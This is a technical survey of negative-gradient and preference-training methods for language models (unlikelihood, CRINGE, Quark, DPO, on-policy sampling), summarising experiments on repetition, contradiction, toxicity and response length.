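Unlike plain descent, the loss also has a minimum. Welleck and colleagues always combined it with ordinary likelihood training on human text.

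The loss has two versions. The token-level version is offline. It trains on human text and penalises, at each position, every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. The sequence-level version trains on the current model's own output. The model continues a 50-token passage by greedy decoding for 100 tokens, and the loss penalises each token in any n-gram (a run of $n$ tokens) that appeared earlier in the continuation.

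They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and measured what fraction of four-word sequences in its greedy continuations were repeats. Crowdworkers also compared continuations with those of the likelihood model, this time using beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once:

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences (%) | Perplexity | Preferred to likelihood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
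| Likelihood only | 44.2 | 25.6 | – |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3 | 26.9 | 57 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7 | 25.4 | 71 |
| Both | 5.8 | 26.7 | 82 |
| Human text | 0.6 | – | 85 |

The 57% comes from only 30 comparisons and isn't statistically significant. The first two rows are a fair test of an offline negative gradient because both models trained on the same articles. The further improvement from the sequence-level version can't be credited to fresh sampling alone, because that version also has a different penalty, which applies to actual repeats instead of every earlier token.

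For the sequence-level version, the best positive-only control used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Fine-tuning it on the human text by likelihood alone reduced repetition from 50.6% to 46.0%, while sequence-level unlikelihood reduced it to 4.2%. Imitating more human text was not enough to fix the repetition. But the two methods differ in both the sign of the gradient and the source of the text, and nobody separated these effects by training GPT-2 to imitate its own non-repetitive continuations.

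Mode-seeking is a poor explanation for this success. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Because the largest probability in a distribution is never smaller than the sum of the squared probabilities, the softmax formula implies that a small downward push on that token makes every alternative more likely. Sequence-level unlikelihood therefore moves probability away from the mode at the positions it penalises. The number of different words in the greedy continuations rose from 10,800 to 13,100, compared with 19,800 in human text.

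Welleck and colleagues also tried penalising a random 10% of the tokens in the model's continuations, whether or not they were repeats. On validation data this cut repetition from 42.9% to 25.3%. Penalising actual repeats cut it to 13.0%, so the random penalty achieved more than half of that reduction. Some of the benefit thus came from lowering the probability of tokens the model tended to generate, without any information about which ones were bad. Penalising 90% of the tokens did not reduce repetition in greedily decoded text.

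Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, objected that unlikelihood also promotes irrelevant tokens. Their alternative contrasts the correct next token with the 60 tokens before it and leaves all other logits alone. On a small GPT-2 model, token- and sequence-level unlikelihood together cut repetition from 50.9% to 14.4%. The contrastive loss cut it to 0.8%, below the 1.1% in human text, but raised perplexity on short passages from 26 to 64. This loss used only stored text, so the task did not require on-policy negatives.

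### Stored examples of contradictions

Programs can't detect contradiction as easily as repetition, so Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, took their negative examples from Dialogue NLI, a dataset that labels pairs of sentences as consistent, neutral or contradictory. These labels were derived from crowdworkers' tags of the facts stated in each sentence. Li and colleagues trained on the acceptable pairs with a likelihood loss and on the contradictory pairs with an unlikelihood loss.

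A model trained only to imitate dialogue assigned a high probability to contradictions, perhaps because they share so many words with the sentences they contradict. It rated a neutral reply as more probable than a contradictory one only 18% of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 78% and increased the perplexity of contradictions from 12.5 to 249.

The imitation model wasn't trained on the Dialogue NLI pairs, so it isn't a strict positive-only control. But learning from the acceptable replies can't explain the gain, because those replies also became less likely. The perplexity of one group of consistent replies rose from 17.5 to 26.6, even though the loss directly trained the model to make them more likely. This looks like an early case of likelihood displacement, and the margin grew only because the probability of the contradictions fell much further. In a second test with full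 dialogues, the acceptable replies did become more likely. Both tests scored prepared sentences, so neither measured how often the model would contradict itself in conversation.

Li and colleagues also applied unlikelihood training to repeats in the model's own replies. On long answers to questions, this gave a repetition rate of 5.5%, compared with 62% for likelihood training on the same dialogues.

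### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, gave the lost probability a destination. For each token of a bad reply, their loss draws an alternative from the model's five most likely other tokens, then contrasts the two logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,z_- - z_+}\big)$$

The update lowers the bad token's logit by an amount proportional to $p_-/(p_- + p_+)$ and raises the alternative's by the same amount. If the bad token has a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.3, this ratio is 0.67. If the bad token's probability then falls to 0.01 while the alternative's stays at 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.03. Because the model already favours the alternative, this loss fits the mode-seeking explanation better than unlikelihood does.

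CRINGE stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". In the first round, the model trains on stored good and bad replies, the good ones by ordinary likelihood. It then writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them, and the model trains again on the enlarged dataset. Adolphs and colleagues tested this on a dialogue model with 400 million parameters:

| Model | Safe replies to toxic prompts (%) | Replies without contradictions (%) |
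|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 79.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| CRINGE, first round | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| CRINGE, with its own replies | 99.9 | 96.5 |

The classifier that scored safety had also labelled the training replies, which could inflate the scores in the last row. But a separate toxicity detector gave similar results, with 97.5% after the first round and 99.9% at the end. The only likelihood-trained baseline in the table is the model before training, so the effect of the negative term can't be separated from the effect of imitating the good replies. The last step added both good and bad replies written by the model, so its effect reflects the fresh data as a whole. That step brought no average gain on open-ended conversation, and performance on unfamiliar topics fell slightly.

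### Quark, which has no negative gradient

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) addressed the same problems without lowering the log-probability of any sample. The method samples text from the current model, scores it, sorts all the samples so far into five groups by reward, and prefixes each sample with a token for its group. It then trains the model to maximize the likelihood of every sample, good or bad, given its token, with a KL penalty that keeps the model near the original. To get good text, the user supplies the token for the best group.

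On prompts that tend to draw toxic text from GPT-2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. PPO, which has a negative gradient, reached 4.4% with slightly less fluent text. Variants of the method gave these results on validation data, where perplexity is a larger model's rating of the generated text:

| Source of new samples | Samples used in training | Toxic (%) | Perplexity |
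|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All groups | 3.5 | 12.7 |
| Original model | All groups | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Current model, best token | Best group only | 1.4 | 21.9 |
| Current model, no token | Best group only | 14.6 | 14.2 |

In Quark, sampling from the original model instead of the current one made toxic output about five times as common. This result is early evidence that fresh sampling can help a lot without a negative gradient. The bad samples still helped define what the best token means, so Quark isn't quite the same as imitating good samples. Training on the best group alone gave the least toxic text, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43, so a positive-only method can also narrow the distribution severely. The last two rows are hard to reconcile, since a token that never varies should carry no information.

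Adding a negative gradient to Quark still helped in a test on repetition. Human raters gave an average overall score of 1.96 to the likelihood model, 2.77 to Quark, 3.00 to unlikelihood and 3.87 to Quark and unlikelihood combined. Unlikelihood has an advantage on this task that has little to do with the sign of its gradient. It identifies the repeated tokens, while Quark receives one score for the whole text.

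### From unwanted text to preference pairs

By 2019, He and Glass's penalty on frequent replies, sequence-level unlikelihood and Li and colleagues' repetition loss had all combined on-policy generation with a negative gradient. CRINGE did so in rounds, using replies from the previous round's model. None of these experiments varied on-policy generation and the negative gradient separately. Tajwar and colleagues later did, in a study that included best-of-N fine-tuning with an added unlikelihood-style term.

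DPO combined paired examples, a reference policy and a weight that shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows. *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples* (2020) had already used pairs, training models to keep a fixed gap in log-likelihood between a sentence and an altered version of it. Unlikelihood and CRINGE also had penalties that weakened, but they did so token by token, whereas DPO's weight depends on the whole pair. DPO uses the reference policy to keep the model close to sensible language, which the earlier methods had mostly done through likelihood training on good text.

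Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, carried the older approach into preference training. Their Pairwise CRINGE loss applies likelihood to the chosen response and CRINGE to the rejected one, and multiplies the sum by a gate:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right)\Big[-\log \pi(y_w|x) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l)\Big], \qquad M = \log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$$

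When $b = 0$ and $\tau = 1/\beta$, the gate has the same form as DPO's weight but without a reference policy. The gate's own gradient also widens the margin. Xu and colleagues used no KL penalty and saw no degradation.

They trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 human preference pairs from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following. For a second round, the model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. Binary CRINGE treats the two responses as simply good and bad, without a gate. The figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model, according to a judge model:

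| Loss | Human pairs only (%) | With the model's own pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise CRINGE, on–off gate | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0 | 54.7 |

The SFT model scored 36.7%, so training on the stored pairs added 9 to 15 points, and training on the model's own pairs added only 2 to 3 more. That smaller gain may come partly from the new prompts. PPO, which samples on-policy throughout, scored 48.5%. This was below offline DPO, but with 805 test prompts, a gap of two points could be due to chance.

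It is unclear how much of the first-round gain came from the negative gradient, because no run trained on the chosen responses alone. Binary CRINGE came close, because its best $\alpha$ in that round was 0.005. This capped the gradient on a rejected token's logit at 0.005 in magnitude, while the gradient on a chosen token's logit could approach 1. Most of its nine-point gain over the SFT model therefore probably came from imitating the chosen responses. DPO, which gives the two responses' gradients equal weight, did about four points better on the same pairs.

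## The controlled study that varied sampling and negative gradients separately

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues made the comparison that the early experiments lacked. They ran methods from all four cells of the grid on a common set of tasks, ranging from a toy problem to instruction following. They varied the freshness of the samples and the presence of a negative gradient separately, then combined the two. Most statements of the hypothesis about negative gradients follow their study.

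Tajwar and colleagues' main claim differs between versions of the paper. In the preprint's abstract, they credit methods that sample on-policy *or* lower the probability of some responses, while the abstract in the conference proceedings has *and* instead. The *or* wording fits the experiments better, because most of them test one of the two at a time. They tested the combination only on the toy problem and on tasks about response length.

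### The tasks

The toy problem is a bandit in which the prompt is a single token and the response is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. A response's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards, and a token's reward depends only on its number $a$. There are two reward functions:

$$R_1(a) = \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a-70}{10}\Big)^2\right), \qquad R_2(a) = \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a-20}{10}\Big)^2\right)$$

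To build the reference policy, Tajwar and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and sorted them into 100 bins, one for each token. The curve is centred near token 15, which scores about 0.78 under $R_2$ and almost nothing under $R_1$. Under the reference policy, token 70 is about an eighth as likely as token 20, so a response of all 70s is roughly a billion times less likely than one of all 20s.

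$R_1$ is still learnable because the reward is averaged over tokens. About one in 20 of the reference policy's tokens lies within ten of the peak, where the reward is at least 0.37, so ten sampled responses usually contain several of them. The policy can therefore learn from parts of the best response even though the whole response is very rare. This may explain why the bandit results differ from the one-step theory, in which reverse KL is slow to promote rare good responses. The theory gives every response its own logit, so a policy can't assemble a good response from parts it has already seen.

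The second group of tasks uses a real language model, Pythia-1.4B, and a reward based only on length:

| Task | Preferred response | Best length under the reference policy | Stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Unlikely | Similar to the reference policy's own |
| Mode Length | The one closer to 203 tokens, the average | Likely | Similar to the reference policy's own |
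| Skew Length | The shorter one | Unlikely | 95% cut to a random, mostly short length |

The on-policy methods here optimise a reward model learned from the stored pairs, as in practice, but the experimenters can check the true reward by counting tokens. Skew Length separates the location of the best responses from the *coverage* of the data, meaning how well the stored responses match what the policy produces. *The Importance of Online Data* later used coverage as the basis for a theoretical account of the gap between online and offline methods. Tajwar and colleagues left out the fourth combination, where the best length is the usual one but the stored data are unusual.

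The last two tasks use more realistic preferences. For AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B generated two responses to each prompt, and a "gold" reward model, used in place of human judges, labeled one as preferred. For UltraFeedback, the responses came from various models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The policy was Mistral 7B, already fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's responses, and the gold reward model had 13 billion parameters.

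Tajwar and colleagues expected both datasets to resemble the tasks in which the best responses are unlikely under the reference policy, because judges tend to prefer longer responses than that policy usually produces. They relied on *A Long Way To Go* (2023), which attributes the link between length and reward to imbalances in the preference data and weaknesses in reward models.

### Controlling how stale the samples are

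Every method uses the same training loop. It collects a batch of $B$ responses, either from the current policy or from the stored dataset, and scores them if the method needs scores. It then splits the batch into minibatches of $M$ responses and makes one update on each. After going through the batch $T$ times, it collects a new batch.

In the length experiments with PPO and RWR, $M$ was 64. If $B$ is also 64 and $T$ is 1, every update uses responses from the current policy. If $B$ is 256, the loop makes four updates per batch, and the last uses responses sampled from the policy as it was three updates earlier. Each update still uses 64 responses that haven't been trained on before, so $B$ changes the age of the responses but not the number per update. Raising $T$ also makes the data older, but it means training on each response several times.

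Varying $B$ is the cleanest manipulation in the study, because the loss and the amount of data per update stay the same. But it covers only a small part of the range between on-policy and offline training, because data that are three updates old are much closer to on-policy than a dataset collected before training began is.

| Task | Methods | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, $R_1$ | Best-of-N | Faster learning and higher reward |
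| Bandit, $R_2$ | Best-of-N | The same, but smaller |
| Min Length | PPO, RWR, REINFORCE | Shorter responses, apart from some unstable runs |
| Mode Length | PPO, RWR, REINFORCE | Almost none, with occasional instability |
| Skew Length | PPO, RWR, REINFORCE | Shorter responses, and for PPO a larger effect than in Min Length |
| AlpacaFarm | RWR, REINFORCE | Higher reward |

Best-of-N and RWR have no negative gradient, yet fresher samples improved both. The strongest form of the hypothesis, that fresh sampling contributes nothing of its own, is therefore wrong, at least on these tasks. Fresher samples also improved REINFORCE, which does have negative coefficients here because the rewards are centred on their mean.

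The Mode Length result fits the view that fresh samples matter less when good responses are already common, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The reference policy's responses already average the target length, so no method has much to gain, and testing almost any part of the training method would give the same result.

Reusing samples did less harm. On Min Length, PPO performed about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, and best-of-N did better with two passes than with one. On Skew Length, two or four passes beat one, but PPO became unstable at eight. In the bandit, reuse generally slowed RWR's learning, although it learned faster with $T=5$ than with $T=2$, and faster with $T=10$ than with $T=7$.

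Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reused samples to its clipping, which best-of-N lacks. Raising the probability of old responses pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them, which reduces exploration. Negative coefficients would offset part of that pull, as the earlier analysis of baselines on stored data implies. A negative gradient could therefore help with stale data for a reason unrelated to mode-seeking. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) later compared several algorithms and found that online DPO, which has a negative gradient, was the most robust to samples from older versions of the policy.

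### Adding a negative gradient to stored data

For the second comparison, Tajwar and colleagues returned to the bandit and trained only on stored responses, ten per prompt, all sampled from the reference policy. They compared best-of-N, RWR and IPO with a version of best-of-N that also pushes down the nine losing responses:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}|x) + \beta\sum_{y_j \neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j|x)$$

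$\beta$ is the strength of the push, not a KL penalty, and was usually 1. The winner then has a coefficient of +1 and each loser −1, averaging −0.8. Arnal and colleagues' later analysis of stored data predicts collapse once the average coefficient falls to zero, and this loss did become unstable and fell towards minus infinity. Tajwar and colleagues fixed this by pushing a response down only while its probability was above a threshold. This has much the same effect as the taper in TOPR, since it stops updates on bad responses that are already rare.

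With this fix, the added term improved best-of-N substantially under both reward functions and nearly closed the gap to IPO. This comparison isolates the negative gradient better than any other in the study, because the two versions differ only by one term in the loss and use the same judgement of which of the ten responses was best. Tajwar and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each bandit experiment, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

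The two versions still don't use the same data, because plain best-of-N ignores nine of the ten responses and the new term uses all of them. RWR doesn't control for this difference. It trains on every response with a positive weight, but in practice it ignored the poor responses almost as completely as best-of-N did. It normalised the rewards and usually divided them by 0.1, so a response one standard deviation above the average got about 22,000 times the weight of an average one.

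IPO had more information than any of the other methods because it trained on all 45 pairs that the ten responses to each prompt could form, and so could learn from the full ranking. Its remaining lead over best-of-N with the push-down term may come from that ranking rather than from a better form of negative gradient. IPO also moved further from the reference policy than the positive-only methods, but under $R_1$ it achieved higher reward at a given distance. Under $R_2$, its lead over RWR was smaller.

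In a simpler bandit with one-token responses, the result reversed, and best-of-N beat IPO under $R_2$. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that imitation is good enough when there are only 100 possible responses. Averaging rewards across tokens may also matter. With one token per response and the peak in a likely region, the best of ten samples is usually close to the peak, so imitating it works well. With ten tokens, the average reward varies only about a third as much between responses, and even the best of ten samples contains many poor tokens. Best-of-N imitates those tokens too, whereas a method that compares winners with losers can cancel out what they share.

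For language models, the comparison was between DPO and Pref-FT, which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses:

| Task | DPO compared with Pref-FT |
|---|---|
| Min Length | Much shorter responses |
| Skew Length | Much shorter responses |
| Mode Length | About the same |
| AlpacaFarm | Larger gain in reward |
| UltraFeedback | Larger gain in reward |

The length tasks are unusually favorable to DPO. Pref-FT imitates the shorter response in each pair, so the best it can do is reproduce the lengths of the chosen responses. DPO only has to widen the margin between the two responses, which it can do by moving probability to responses much shorter than any in the data. On Min Length it ended with single-token responses, which would be useless to a user but earn almost the maximum reward. DPO's tendency to move probability outside the stored pairs can ruin real text, but it doesn't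 lower the reward on these tasks.

AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback don't have this problem to the same degree, and DPO still did better on both. That is good evidence that contrastive training learns more from stored pairs than imitating the chosen responses does. It is weaker evidence that the negative gradient causes the gain, because Pref-FT never sees the rejected responses. Quark showed that a positive-only method can learn from bad samples if a token marks them as bad. Tajwar and colleagues cite Quark but didn't run such a control on their own pairs.

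### Combining fresh samples with a negative gradient

The combined methods, online DPO and online IPO, appear below as on-policy DPO and IPO. Tajwar and colleagues report final results and training times for several methods. The bandit results are rewards under $R_1$, where higher is better, and the other results are average response lengths in tokens, where lower is better. Reported uncertainties are in brackets.

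| Method | Samples | Negative gradient | Bandit, $R_1$ | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | Stored | Yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| RWR | Fresh | No | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Fresh | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

On-policy DPO or IPO had the best result in every column, though two of those were ties. On-policy IPO also beat offline IPO under $R_2$. All the methods performed about equally well on Mode Length.

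Whether fresh samples or negative gradients matter more depends on the task. In the bandit, IPO does 0.10 worse without fresh samples, while replacing it with on-policy RWR, which has no negative gradient, makes the result only 0.04 worse. On Min Length, DPO reaches the same final length without fresh samples, while switching to RWR adds about 65 tokens. Even so, RWR cuts the average from about 203 tokens to 66, roughly two thirds of the possible reduction, without a negative gradient. On Skew Length, the two changes worsen results by similar amounts.

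The bandit probably overstates the value of fresh samples for preference training. It has no learned reward model, so an on-policy method receives the true reward of every new response it tries. An offline method never gets this new information, and a learned reward model can't supply it. Of the tasks in the table, only the two length tasks use a learned reward model, and on one of them offline DPO reached the same final length as on-policy DPO.

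On the other task, on-policy DPO cut the average response from 11.8 tokens to zero, but this difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the offline result. PPO and RWR differ by 45 tokens on Min Length, which is about as large as their combined uncertainty, and they have the same average on Skew Length. The on-policy results therefore offer little firm evidence that PPO's negative gradient helps. The evidence that on-policy DPO outperforms on-policy RWR is somewhat stronger.

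On-policy DPO was also fast. It converged on both length tasks in 0.4 hours on a single graphics processor:

| Method | Min Length (hours) | Skew Length (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| RWR | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| PPO | 4.84 | 7.26 |
| On-policy DPO | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On Skew Length, offline DPO stopped improving sooner but reached a worse solution. These times may not carry over to ordinary tasks. Generating text is the slow part of on-policy training, and a model that has learned to write one-token responses can generate them almost instantly, so a method that shortens responses early gets faster as it trains. Training a chat model would instead get slower as its responses grew, because judges prefer longer answers.

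Tajwar and colleagues argue that combining on-policy sampling with a negative gradient helps because sampling supplies responses in regions that the stored data miss, and the contrastive loss then quickly moves probability among the responses in each batch. They describe the contrastive loss as giving a stronger learning signal with lower variance, and conjecture that a formal theory of the negative gradient might start from variance. This variance-based explanation fits the zero-mean identity but differs from mode-seeking, which the same study uses to unify its theory.

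Tajwar and colleagues never ran on-policy DPO on AlpacaFarm or UltraFeedback. That gap matters more because *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* later found that on-policy data was three times as effective as static data for DPO with Llama 3, but only 0.4 times as effective with Zephyr. Zephyr started from the same kind of model as the UltraFeedback experiment, a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat. If Tajwar and colleagues had run on-policy DPO on that model, the fresh responses might have made the results worse.

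### Which responses gained probability

To see how the negative gradient worked, Tajwar and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses during offline training. DPO widened the margin much more than Pref-FT did, as its loss would suggest. But the chosen response did not always become more likely:

| Setting | Loss | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
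| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | DPO | Falls | Falls |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | Pref-FT | Rises | Rises |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | DPO | Rises | Falls |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | Pref-FT | Rises | Rises |

On AlpacaFarm, DPO achieved higher reward than Pref-FT while making both the preferred and rejected responses in the stored pairs less likely. The improvement must therefore have come from responses outside those pairs. Tajwar and colleagues call this extrapolation and warn that it can produce bad responses as well as good ones. The result also complicates the idea that a negative gradient works by concentrating probability on known good responses, since those responses became less likely.

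The study attributes the different pattern on UltraFeedback mainly to the data. A pair there might contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, which differ more in content than two responses from the same small model. A model with enough capacity can then raise the probability of the chosen response while lowering that of the rejected one. This agrees with the later analysis of gradient entanglement, in which shared wording lowers the chosen response's probability. But the UltraFeedback model was also five times as large, had different prior training and learned from a different dataset, so comparing the two settings doesn't show which difference mattered.

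The bandit experiment varied only the number of prompts in the training data. With few prompts, IPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With many prompts, both fell, and the probability shifted to responses outside the data. Tajwar and colleagues interpret this as a limit on capacity, since a small network can fit a few pairs separately but not many.

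There is also a simpler reason to expect falling probabilities in this setting. The reference policy wrote both responses in each pair, so for new pairs of the same kind, the average of the two log-ratios is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[a_w + a_l] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

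Any change to the policy lowers this average, whatever the loss. The average log-probability of the chosen responses can rise only if that of the rejected ones falls by more. Suppose training raises the divergence to 5. If the margin is 8, the average log-ratios are −1 for the chosen responses and −9 for the rejected ones. If the margin is 12, they are +1 and −11. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses therefore doesn't by itself mean training has gone wrong.

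Pairs from other models, as in UltraFeedback, aren't subject to this constraint, so the probabilities of both responses can rise together. But Pref-FT also raised both on AlpacaFarm, which can't happen on average for new samples from the reference policy. The AlpacaFarm pairs must have differed from such samples, and the identity can't fully explain the curves there.

None of these curves shows whether the policy became more concentrated, because the margin can widen whether or not it did. The language-model experiments measure reward, length and likelihood, so they can't confirm the paper's theoretical link between the negative gradient and mode-seeking.

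### How well the comparisons isolate the negative gradient

The on-policy comparisons vary more than the sign of the gradient. PPO has clipping and a value network that RWR lacks, and the number of responses per prompt also differs between methods. PPO and RWR used one response per prompt in the language-model experiments, so RWR could give a response a large weight because its prompt was easy. On-policy DPO removes that source of noise by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The noise matters less in the length tasks, where the same length earns the same reward on every prompt, but its effect could be considerable on ordinary chat prompts. A closer control would have ranked the same group of fresh responses and trained only on the winners.

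The methods classed as having a negative gradient also lower the probability of responses in different ways, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. For example, the modified best-of-N applied a constant downward push until a response fell below the threshold, while IPO's push weakened as the margin approached its target, which was 10 in the bandit.

The two sides of the grid also differ in their use of a learned reward model. On the language-model tasks, on-policy methods learned from the reward model's scores, while offline DPO learned directly from the pairs. If a reward model generalises better from limited data than a policy does, as Swamy and colleagues argue, some of the on-policy gain comes from the reward model rather than the sampling. An inaccurate reward model would instead reduce the gain. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how the reward model's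 quality affects the results. The comparisons that varied only $B$ avoid this problem because every run in them used a reward model.

The study is also limited by the size of its models. The bandit policy had 0.9 million parameters, and the on-policy language-model results came from a model with 1.4 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model was used only in the offline comparison. A stronger model may already give good responses a reasonable probability before preference training, and in these experiments on-policy sampling and negative gradients both helped least when that was true.

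Tajwar and colleagues also looked for support in other researchers' published results on AlpacaFarm. Offline methods that imitate weighted or labelled responses did no better than ordinary SFT. Quark and a similar method that samples from the model improved on SFT, and PPO and offline DPO tied for the best results. This order matches the grid, with sampling and negative gradients each improving results. But these were complete methods designed to compete with each other, so the rankings also reflect differences in tuning, regularisation and the use of reward models. The tie is more informative, because offline DPO matched PPO without sampling new responses.

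## Does the benefit depend on how likely good responses already are?

Tajwar and colleagues concluded from the bandit and length tasks that fresh sampling and negative gradients matter most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference policy. They suggest that supervised training on stored data may be enough if good responses are already common.

The part about negative gradients is hard to reconcile with the softmax calculation, in which pushing one response down mostly favours responses that are already likely. Suppose a policy gives two bad answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3999, and gives the only good answer, G, 0.0001. With a separate logit for each answer, a step of size 1 that pushes B down also lowers G, to about 0.00008, because A gains so much. Pushing A down leaves G almost unchanged, so neither step makes the good answer noticeably more likely.

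### How training could still reach an unlikely response

The simplest answer is that the chosen response is itself the best one. If a pair has G as the chosen response and A as the rejected one, raising G's logit by 1 and lowering A's by 1 makes G about 4.4 times as likely. Raising G's logit alone makes it 2.7 times as likely, so the negative term helps. But removing A completely could multiply G's probability by 2.5 at most, whereas each further unit on G's own logit multiplies it by about 2.7 as long as G stays rare. Most of the increase therefore comes from the positive term, which supervised training also has. This explanation also requires the data to contain G.

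Shared parameters offer a way to reach responses that the data don't contain. Suppose that training can change only one number, $w$, which controls how strongly the policy favours short responses:

$$\pi_w(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-wL(y)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_w(y)}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[L] - L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the length of the response. If the chosen responses average 150 tokens and the rejected ones 250, supervised training on the chosen ones stops when the policy's average reaches 150. In a contrastive loss the policy's average cancels, leaving a difference of $250 - 150 = 100$ tokens however short the policy's responses have become. Training therefore keeps pushing $w$ up, and DPO's shrinking weight only slows this. This would explain how DPO went beyond the stored lengths in the length tasks, but going beyond them helps only if the reward keeps improving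 in the same direction. If the best length were 100 tokens, training could overshoot unless the data included pairs in which the shorter response lost.

A policy might also reach a rare response by elimination. Pushing down the most likely bad responses makes the others more likely, so on-policy sampling finds the next bad ones and training pushes those down in turn. But if the remaining responses gain probability in proportion to what they already had, raising a good response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 means eliminating bad responses that held 99.9% of the original probability. GRPO can't start this process when rewards are 0 and 1, because the advantages are all zero in a group where every attempt fails. Elimination is more plausible when responses share features, so that one update can suppress a whole class of them.

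### When supervised and contrastive training tie

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested what preference training adds when the supervised data are already good. They fine-tuned several models on a teacher model's responses to 10% of a set of user prompts. For the other 90%, they paired a teacher response with one from the fine-tuned model, had a critic model pick the better one, and trained with DPO. They compared this with supervised training on a teacher's responses to all the prompts.

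With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, DPO raised the win rate by more than ten points over supervised training for most of the models. But supervised training on GPT-4's own responses did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, DPO added little or nothing.

Tajwar and colleagues cite this as support for their claim, since the methods tie when the critic's favourite responses are common in the data. But responses that are common in the data may still be unlikely under the reference policy. This may have been true of GPT-4's responses, which Sharma and colleagues assume were much better than those of the fine-tuned models. If so, the negative gradient added nothing where their claim implies it should help. The results fit a simpler rule, that imitation is enough when the stored responses are about as good as the critic can recognise. DPO's gain with the weaker teacher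 fits the length calculation, because the contrast between two mediocre responses can move the policy towards responses better than either.

Their bandit experiment tests a case where good responses are unlikely. It has 100 actions, with a teacher whose choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and a student whose choices centre on the 40th. They fitted a reward model to 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, which included almost no good ones, and calculated the optimal KL-regularised policy exactly. That policy improved on the student but earned less than simple imitation of the teacher. A negative gradient could not have closed the gap, because they calculated the policy without gradient training.

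### What sampling can find

If a good response has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Probability of a good response | 8 samples | 64 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63% |

For small $p$ the chance is close to $np$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same approximation for the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure. GRPO learns only from such groups, so doubling a tiny success rate roughly doubles the number of useful groups.

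A training run covers many prompts, so a success that is rare on each one may still occur often enough overall for RL to reinforce it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often it must occur in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which the usual tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. By changing the training games, they controlled how often a model tried the switch before RL began. They then trained with a form of GRPO and counted the groups of attempts in which at least one would switch and win.

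A run had even odds of learning to switch when the expected number of groups of this kind was about 35. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. RL instead reduced its already low probability by a quarter to a half. GRPO's negative coefficients did not prevent this, because the usual tool still won most games and kept being rewarded. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch.

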